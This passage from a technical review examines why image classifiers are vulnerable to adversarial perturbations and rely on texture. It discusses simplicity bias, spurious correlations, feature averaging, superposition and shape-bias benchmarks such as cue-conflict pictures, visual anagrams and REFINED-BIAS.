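Weak attacks on a standard network mostly find bugs, and strong ones almost always change features. Crawford and colleagues explain that a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than a feature, while the gradient tends to point towards features once the budget is large enough. They saw the same trend on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the share of successful attacks on a standard network with a $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10 was 34.7% at 3/255 and 10.3% at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues made their relabelled CIFAR-10 sets with an $\ell_2$ budget that comes to about 2/255 per value when spread evenly over a picture. This is in the range where Crawford and colleagues find a mixture of bugs and features, which may partly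 explain why networks trained on those sets learned a lot about the real classes but far from everything, though the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. With it, the share of successful attacks at 1/255 with a $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that altered the features averaged 0.38, the same as for standard training, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation thus seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before, while adversarial training addresses both weaknesses.

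Two limitations of the measure affect the proportions. The cut-off of 0.10 favors the feature account, since a perturbation can pass it even when a bug causes much of its success, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between features and bugs. The four comparison networks also share an architecture and training recipe with the network under attack, so the measure would count a flaw that every ResNet-50 develops, whatever the data, as a feature of the data. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer well between supervised architectures, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

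A more basic problem is that the shares describe only what one attack finds. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, where a standard attack on a standard network would be expected to change features nearly every time, the Nakkiran-style attack still obtained the target label for 98.1% of the images while barely affecting the comparison networks. Bugs therefore still exist at larger budgets, even though the standard attack stops using them.

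With that qualification, and with 0.10 as the dividing line, features play a part in about 36% of successful ordinary gradient attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, 60% at 3/255 and more than 99% at 8/255, the usual benchmark budget. For an adversarially trained network at 8/255, the figure is about 63%. No single percentage holds for adversarial examples in general, because an attacker who looks for bugs instead of features can find one for almost any image.

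## Causes of fragility in the training process and the network

When the data allow a rule that is both accurate and robust, a network's fragility depends on which of the many low-loss solutions training finds and on how the network stores what it has learned.

The smallest case is a regression problem with one training example. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study inputs with one signal coordinate, which determines the label, and many nuisance coordinates unrelated to it. A rule that uses only the signal makes no errors and is unaffected by changes to the nuisance coordinates. Gradient descent on a linear model cannot reach that rule if it starts from zero, because every step adds a multiple of a training example to the weights, including the example's nuisance values. Suppose there are 50,000 nuisance coordinates with variance 1, and the signal has variance 1,000. If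 the weights are the best multiple of the single training example, the model's squared error on new inputs is about 5% of the error from always predicting zero. The nuisance part of a new input has a length of about 224 but typically moves the prediction by only 0.21, because its direction is random. A perturbation of length 4.7 in the direction of the training example's nuisance values moves the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the label. Reducing this sensitivity requires more training examples.

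### Preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that when two features both predict the label perfectly, networks ignore the less simple one. So training does not reward features only for their usefulness. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows.

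One of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. In the first, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five slabs, so a classifier needs four thresholds. Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling a coordinate's values among the examples, which removes its relation to the label, and measuring how well the network's scores still separated the classes (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The measure fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the first coordinate but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the others, so the network had ignored 49 perfect predictors. Networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck, similarly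 used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

This preference makes a network fragile because a boundary at zero on the simple coordinate passes within 0.1 of the nearest examples, while a boundary that also used the slabs could stay further away. The preference can also reduce clean accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate ambiguous for 10% of the examples, so that a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using the slabs could still reach 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple coordinate, although they would have switched to the slabs if usefulness alone determined which features they learn. This is a direct test, but only on constructed data, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to natural images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute researchers' reliance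 on such datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and give a rigorous account of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity cannot explain every case of reliance on spurious features. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) constructed tasks in which the signal fully determines the label, a linear boundary on the signal is enough to classify every example, and the spurious feature is only partly predictive. These are cases of screening, which Rajput's theorem does not cover. In one task, the classifier had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and an added "background" value usually matched the label during training but never did at test time. Test accuracy fell as the correlation in training grew stronger.

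Nagarajan and colleagues trace classifiers' reliance on spurious features to two skews that a spurious correlation produces in the data, one geometric and one statistical. When the data had neither skew, the linear classifiers they analysed ignored the spurious feature. They also demonstrated the effects of both skews in fully connected networks and ResNets.

The geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier when a linear boundary can separate the classes. Among classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, it has the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, each with a signal, a background and its own noise pattern. The signal is +1 or −1, and its sign always matches the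 label. The background is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 900 images. Each noise pattern has squared length 400 and no overlap with the others.

A classifier that uses only the signal needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. Another classifier puts a weight of 0.5 on the signal and 0.1 on the background. The 900 ordinary images score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In the 100 exceptions the two contributions cancel, and the classifier makes up the missing 1 by memorising each image's noise, which adds 1/400 per image to the sum of squared weights. The total is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.51, so this classifier is better under the max-margin criterion than the one that uses only the signal. On a new exception the contributions cancel again, and the memorised noise doesn't help.

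Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, used similar numbers in a synthetic test and found that logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature. They show that the max-margin criterion penalises using a direction in inverse proportion to its variance, so features that vary more are penalised less. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. When there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, whitening led to nearly perfect accuracy on new data in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label.

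The statistical skew can matter even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Let the signal and the background both be +1 or −1, with the background matching the label in a share $p$ of the examples. Early in training, the majority raises the weight on the background. Under an exponential loss, the weight stops rising only when the exceptions pull back equally hard, at

$$w_{\text{background}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

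or about 1.10 for $p=0.9$. The weight on the signal keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The background weight is about 17% of the signal weight after 1,000 units of training time and still about 8% after a million. Gradient descent therefore keeps some reliance on the background for any realistic length of training, although a perfect rule without it exists.

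### Averaging over clusters in two-layer networks

A training method's implicit bias is its preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) showed that for data in well-separated clusters, this bias can lead to a network with almost perfect clean accuracy but poor robustness, even though a much more robust network of the same kind exists. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzed gradient descent step by step on similar data and identified the form of the fragile solution.

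Their data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt d$. Random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate scatters the examples around them. Some clusters have the label +1 and the others −1, in similar numbers. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$; half of the neurons count towards +1 and half towards −1. From small initial weights, gradient descent brings the weights of every positive neuron close to

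$$w\approx\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ grows during training. The negative neurons do the same with the negative clusters. Every neuron thus responds to an average of all the clusters in its class. A more robust network would give each cluster its own neuron, with a bias that keeps the neuron at zero for the other clusters.

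With $d=3{,}072$ and ten clusters, five in each class, every centre has length 55.4. Centres of opposite classes are 78.4 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 39.2 from each. An attacker can perturb a positive centre by subtracting a tenth of each of the five positive centres and adding a tenth of each of the five negative ones. The perturbed input contains 0.9 of its own centre, −0.1 of each of the other four positive centres and 0.1 of each negative centre. The averaging network sums these to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the positive class and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the negative class, a tie. The perturbation has length 17.5, so averaging has moved the boundary from 39.2 to 17.5 away from the centre. A network that compared the clusters one at a time would find 0.9 of the correct centre and at most 0.1 of any wrong one.

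In general, perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ are enough to make the averaging network fail, while there is a network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The gap therefore widens as the number of clusters $k$ grows.

In this account, unlike the one based on non-robust features, the network creates the fragile feature by adding together cluster centres that are each robust features on their own. The sum still meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Other networks trained on the same data would form the same sum, so successful transfer of attacks cannot distinguish the two explanations. The perturbation also contains a little of every centre in the target class, which could teach a new network something real about that class, as in the experiments with relabelled images.

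If feature averaging causes fragility, labeling training examples by cluster instead of only by class should lead gradient descent to learn the clusters separately and make the network more robust on the same images. Li and colleagues proved this for their clustered data and tested it with ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained one network on all ten classes and another on only two groups of those classes. On the two-group task, the network trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy as the perturbations grew. When they retrained only the last two layers of a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, two labels gave averaged weights and ten labels gave weights that mostly matched one class each. Detailed labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a ten-output network that was fragile despite almost perfect clean accuracy, although gradient descent does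 not find that network in their setting.

The label experiment supports the mechanism, but it changes the task and therefore which features are useful. It also leaves most of the problem unexplained, because standard CIFAR-10 networks learn from all ten labels and still have robust accuracies close to zero. A class might contain many clusters, such as cats in different poses, but the experiments did not vary the labels at that level.

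The proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters is far more than 3,072 unless the constant is tiny. However, a simulation with ten clusters and $d = 3{,}072$ showed the same averaging. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, object that the attacks in Frei and colleagues' analysis are about as strong as the signal itself and that people could see them. In the example above, the perturbation is almost a third as long as a cluster centre. The outcome also depends on the details of the data and the network. Min and Vidal, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that standard training finds a robust classifier for some mixtures of clusters with centres at right angles. In earlier work, they found that a different activation function can make the implicit bias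 favour robustness.

### Slow learning in directions with little variation

Haldar and colleagues propose that many networks are fragile because training stops too early. They distinguish between directions in pixel space along which images vary a lot, called on-manifold, and directions along which images vary very little, called off-manifold. The names come from the idea that images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

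Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak separates all of them but varies much less. A good boundary therefore depends on the beak. Gradient descent uses the same step size for every direction, and the steps must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the one with the highest variance. Progress in the other directions is slow. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues derived the following numbers of steps to bring the weights within a distance $\tau$ of their best values:

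$$T_{\text{on}}\sim\log\frac1\tau,\qquad T_{\text{off}}\sim\Big(\frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}}{\sigma_{\text{off}}}\Big)^2\log\frac1\tau,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{on}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{off}}$ are the standard deviations in the two kinds of direction. If wing length varies ten times as much as the beak feature, the weight on the beak needs about 100 times as many steps.

This delay can be hard to see in the training loss. Learning wing length alone quickly reduces the loss to a level set by the share of animals with ambiguous wings. If that share is small, training looks finished while the boundary still depends too much on wing length and passes close to many examples. If wing length separated the classes completely, learning it quickly would be enough for a robust classifier.

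The useful-feature account does not predict that robustness will keep improving on the same data and loss after clean accuracy has levelled off. Haldar and colleagues tested whether robustness does so by training small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs and clean accuracy barely changed for most of the training, but robust accuracy kept rising. It rose faster with KFAC, an approximate second-order method that takes larger steps where the loss curves less. With KFAC, the networks reached robust accuracies of about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for a network trained in the standard way on MNIST.

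On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of training with Adam, an ordinary first-order optimiser, gave a robust accuracy of about 60% at 8/255. This would be an extraordinary result for standard training, not far below the top RobustBench entry of March 2021, but it was measured with a projected gradient descent attack that used only four steps and one start. Very long training can also push the loss on correctly classified images so close to zero that its gradient rounds to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls even if a successful perturbation exists. Haldar and colleagues did not report a test with AutoAttack, which could have made this explanation less likely. The experiments therefore show that long training makes networks harder to attack with this method, but are only weak evidence that it makes them robust. The published version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability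 and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), maintains that longer training and second-order optimisation improve robustness significantly.

The gains disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, because batch normalisation favours solutions in which all examples are equally far from the boundary, whereas the max-margin solution keeps the nearest example as far away as possible. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2021) offers another explanation, that batch normalisation shifts a network towards non-robust features. It also finds that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, which is hard to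 reconcile with the claim that more training increases robustness, unless the two trends occur at different stages of training. Either way, more training is unlikely to protect the many image networks that use batch normalisation as standard.

Equal margins may reduce one kind of failure and worsen another. Holstege and colleagues favour them as a defence against spurious correlations, and whitening pushes a linear classifier towards them. If Haldar and colleagues are also right, equal margins can make a classifier both less dependent on the background and easier to attack with small perturbations.

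Haldar and colleagues also use their theory to explain adversarial training. Perturbing the training examples adds variation in directions that had little, which speeds up learning in those directions. This may be another reason adversarial training works, besides its penalty on non-robust features, but their experiments do not separate the two.

### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with 20 neurons can represent 100 features if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. At most 20 directions can be at right angles, so some of the 100 must overlap, and activating one feature slightly changes the network's estimate of others. These errors are usually small because few features are active, and a negative bias can suppress them. But an attacker can change many features at once so that the errors add up.

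For 100 directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the overlap between two of them is typically about 0.2 in size. If an attacker leaves the target feature unchanged but changes the other 99 features by 0.05 each, choosing the sign of each change to match the overlap, the estimate of the target feature moves by about 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference contributes to adversarial vulnerability and may be its main cause. They build on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, which first proposed the link. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstructs them:

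$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. The network stores few features when every feature is active in every example, and stores more in the same 20 dimensions when features are more often zero. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by changing how often features are active. They trained 30 networks, with features active between 100% and 10% of the time, and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but dipped when the network arranged features in opposite pairs.

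Changing how often features are active also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against the trend, because fewer active features leave fewer paths for an attack. They also changed robustness directly through adversarial training, which reduced the number of features stored at a given level of activity. In the networks they compared, the average interference between features was about twice as high without this training. But many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

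If superposition causes fragility, a network can be fragile even when each feature is robust on its own, because it has too few dimensions to keep the features from overlapping. Reducing the overlap should then make the network more robust. The toy experiments support this, but the toy network reconstructs its input rather than classifying it.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect evidence. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct the activations from a small number of learned directions, which should be harder when more features overlap. For the same number of active directions, the reconstruction error was lower in more robust networks. Attacks also activated more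 of the learned directions. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

Both results are consistent with superposition as a cause, but they do not establish it. An attack that changes many ordinary features would also activate more directions, whether or not the features interfere. Adversarial training could lower the reconstruction error by making the network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Adversarial training had this effect on features in the toy model of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, so less superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to reduce the overlap between features in an image network without changing which features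 it uses, and then attack it again.

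## Texture bias and how it is measured

Most of the non-robust features described so far are too faint for people to see, but texture is visible and can survive small perturbations. Even so, a network that identifies animals by their coats may fail on a statue or a drawing. To test whether networks rely on texture in this way, researchers need images in which the shape matches one class and the texture matches another.

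### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by replacing objects with black silhouettes or edge drawings. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, lost much more accuracy than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so either the missing texture or the unfamiliar look of the pictures could explain the errors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures that look more like natural images but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

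Style transfer produced the test pictures by combining an object picture with a texture picture. The algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a pretrained network's features match those of the object picture at each position, while the overall statistics of the features, regardless of position, match those of the texture picture. The object pictures were 160 photographs on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes, which comprised five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The texture pictures were 48 close-ups, three per class. Bottles and clocks have no distinctive surface, so their texture pictures show many bottles or clocks side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly. Each object class was combined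 with each texture class five times, giving 1,280 pictures. The 80 pictures whose object and texture came from the same class were not counted.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16. Shape bias is then

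$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape class and the texture class. Answers that match neither drop out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Telling people to ignore the texture barely changed their answers, and people who had to name the texture still often named the shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) later analysed the answers of those asked to name the texture in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and found that only 14.2% were correct, when guessing would give 6.25%. Shape may dominate human perception that strongly, or people may be unable to recognise many of the textures in these pictures. In the second case,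 the human score of 95.9% partly reflects how the pictures were made.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the training pictures cause the bias. They gave every ImageNet picture the style of a painting, chosen at random from 79,434, and kept its label. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, the outline of a cat still predicts "cat", but the texture carries almost no information about the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this set had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures.

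Repainting also made the task harder. Measured by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the network's five highest scores, ResNet-50 reached 79.0% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 92.9% when trained and tested on the photographs of ImageNet. A network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on repainted pictures, while one trained on repainted pictures reached 82.6% on photographs. Training on repainted pictures instead of photographs lowered top-1 accuracy on photographs, which counts only the highest score, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets recovered most of the loss, and further training on photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also reported that networks trained on repainted pictures were more robust to image distortions, a claim that the next section examines.

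### Why networks learn texture

Convolutional networks can learn shape when the labels require it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting shape and texture, using one or the other as the label. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and training time.

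Texture alone predicts ImageNet labels well. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, modified ResNet-50 networks that collect evidence from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the many dog breeds in ImageNet contribute to this, because dogs of similar shape have to be told apart by their coats. Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar texture bias in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs.

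Data augmentation can strengthen or weaken texture bias. The standard method cuts out a random rectangle covering as little as 8% of the picture and enlarges it to full size, so a crop of a cat may contain fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues replaced random crops with central crops, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and that of AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%. VGG-16 and a fourth network gained about five points each. All four lost 3 to 9 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

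Distorting the colours, blurring the picture and adding noise had the opposite effect to random cropping. The table gives Hermann and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. Each row adds a change to those above it. The shape and texture columns give shares of all cue-conflict pictures.

| Training | Shape named | Texture named | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
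| Colour distortion added | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Architecture mattered less in most of their comparisons. A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, compared with 20.2% for a version that replaced every convolution with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%. Among 16 high-performing ImageNet architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

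The hidden layers of texture-biased networks also contain a lot of information about shape. A linear classifier could identify the shape class of cue-conflict pictures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy, and the texture class with 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape was harder to identify from later layers, so some of the bias arises late, where the network combines features into a decision.

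### Separating the labels from the augmentation

Models might rely mainly on texture because it predicts the labels of the original photographs, or because augmentation makes shape less reliable. These explanations overlap because the model trains on the augmented images. If half the crops of a cat lack an outline, texture becomes the better predictor of the label "cat", even though the original photographs and labels are unchanged.

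The best evidence that training on ImageNet labels favours texture comes from BagNets and Stylized-ImageNet. BagNets show that local patches are enough to predict most labels, but not that an unrestricted network relies on them. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the images so that texture no longer predicts the label. When the same architecture is trained on these images with the same labels, its bias switches from texture to shape, and shape-based decisions rise from 22% to 81%. Repainting also changes much else about the images, such as their colours and fine detail, so removing the link between texture and label may not explain the whole rise.

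The cropping experiment isolates the effect of augmentation better, because the photographs and labels stay the same. Replacing random crops with central crops lowered ResNet-50's preference for texture by about nine points, but the network still chose texture in more than two-thirds of its decisions. Random cropping therefore strengthens a preference that exists without it. Colour distortion, blur and noise weaken that preference by making surface detail less reliable, which is also indirect evidence that relying on texture helps models classify undistorted photographs.

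Hermann and colleagues tried to remove the influence of labels by using self-supervised training. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a supervised one. SimCLR, a contrastive method, gave 37.0%, but supervised training with SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4%. Augmentation thus accounts for SimCLR's advantage over ordinary supervised training, and using labels to learn the features did not increase texture bias. However, the self-supervised networks needed final layers trained on ImageNet labels to classify images. Those layers could still rely on texture because it helps predict the labels, so the experiment does not rule out labels as a cause of texture bias.

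### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Two networks can have the same shape bias even if one recognises shape far more often, because shape bias excludes pictures in which a network identifies neither cue. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 20 of the 1,200 cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 80, while another identifies the shape in 200 and the texture in 800. Both have a shape bias of 20%, although the second identifies the shape ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If the second network's texture decisions fell from 800 to 200, its shape bias would rise to 50% even though it still identified the shape in only 200 pictures.

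Something close to this happened with the rotation network of Hermann and colleagues. Its predictions matched the shape in 14.2% of the pictures, barely more than the supervised network's 13.5%, but matched the texture in only 29.8%, compared with 48.2% for the supervised network. If its texture matches had stayed at 48.2%, its shape bias would have been 22.8% instead of 32.3%. The augmentations in the table are a better case, because the share of predictions that matched the shape more than tripled.

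The choice of permitted answers also affects the ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the cue-conflict pictures. When the networks could answer with any of their labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, on average. Restricting the answers to the benchmark's classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The ratio computed from these averages rose from 16% to 40% with the same networks and pictures.

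*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the pictures and the human test. The texture cue also carries colours and pieces of contour, so a "texture" decision may be a response to either. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background too, so it covers a larger area than the object. The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape when they were unsure.

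### Keeping the texture inside the object

Restricting the texture to the object's outline removes the background problem. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the rest white. People still favoured shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer, which supports the complaint that background texture inflates it. Geirhos and colleagues considered these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separate. Tartaglini and colleagues later built a benchmark on the same idea. Kim and colleagues object that a filled silhouette omits the contours inside an object, such as those of a face or a wheel, and that the benchmark still uses a relative score.

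### Visual anagrams

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the conflict between cues and measured shape by itself. They made pairs of pictures in which both members contain the same 16 square patches, arranged to depict, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. An image generator started from noise and refined both arrangements at once. At every step it estimated how to make the current picture more like a wolf and its rearranged version more like an elephant, then undid the rearrangement in the second estimate and combined the two. Because the patches are identical, a classifier that ignores their arrangement has no basis for giving the two pictures different answers.

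The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

With nine classes, random guessing scores 1/81, about 1.2%. A network cannot raise this score just by becoming worse at texture. BagNets scored near chance, so the joins between patches do not reveal the answer.

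Across 86 networks, the configural score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images and adversarial training with increasing perturbation budgets both greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the configural score. These methods are the best known for raising shape bias, but they seem to change which cue networks follow when shape and texture conflict, without making networks much better at using the arrangement of parts.

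Accuracy on photographs doesn't determine the configural score either. Vision transformers are networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. One had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.35% and a configural score of 23.61%, while SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, had an accuracy of 74.96% and a score of 77.78%. The anagrams look like black paint on a grey background, and SigLIP's training data probably included more paintings than ImageNet does, so a low score may reflect an unfamiliar style as well as poor use of shape. An experiment on another transformer gives more direct evidence that the test measures what Doshi and colleagues intended. Restricting each patch in the middle layers to information from its near neighbours greatly reduced the score, while restricting it to more distant patches had little effect.

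### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues redesigned both the pictures and the score. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Its 6,000 pictures, 300 per class, each show either a shape or a texture without a competing cue.

Eighty-eight people classified pictures from both benchmarks as a check that the cues are recognisable. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance.

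| Benchmark | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The low agreement on cue-conflict textures is consistent with the 14.2% accuracy that Hermann and colleagues calculated from the original experiment. In many of those pictures, people do not have a fair choice between two recognisable cues.

For networks, Kim and colleagues rank all of a network's labels by score and find the position $r_i$ of the correct one for each picture. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r_i$ over the $N$ pictures with that cue:

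$$\text{Sens}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}.$$

A correct label ranked second thus counts as 1/2 and one ranked hundredth as 1/100, whereas accuracy would treat both as failures. Shape preference is the ratio of shape sensitivity to the sum of the two sensitivities. Kim and colleagues also report each sensitivity separately, which distinguishes a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither.

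On this benchmark, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues chose their classes and pictures to make both kinds of cue recognisable to networks, so a score near one half is partly a result of the design and could change with a different selection of shapes and textures. It does not establish that ResNet-50 weighs the cues equally in ordinary photographs. Comparing networks on the same pictures is more informative.

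In such a comparison of ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training significantly increased shape preference on the cue-conflict pictures but not on REFINED-BIAS. The REFINED-BIAS result agrees with the anagram results. The two tests differ on training aimed at shape, including training on stylised images, which increased shape preference on REFINED-BIAS but barely affected the anagram score. This may be because REFINED-BIAS counts a distinctive part of an object as shape, while the anagrams test only the arrangement of patches. Shape preference is also a ratio, so it could rise because a network became less sensitive to texture.

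### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when they weaken one cue and leave the others mostly intact. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, which they call global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, with class names instead of icons on the response screen.

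The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

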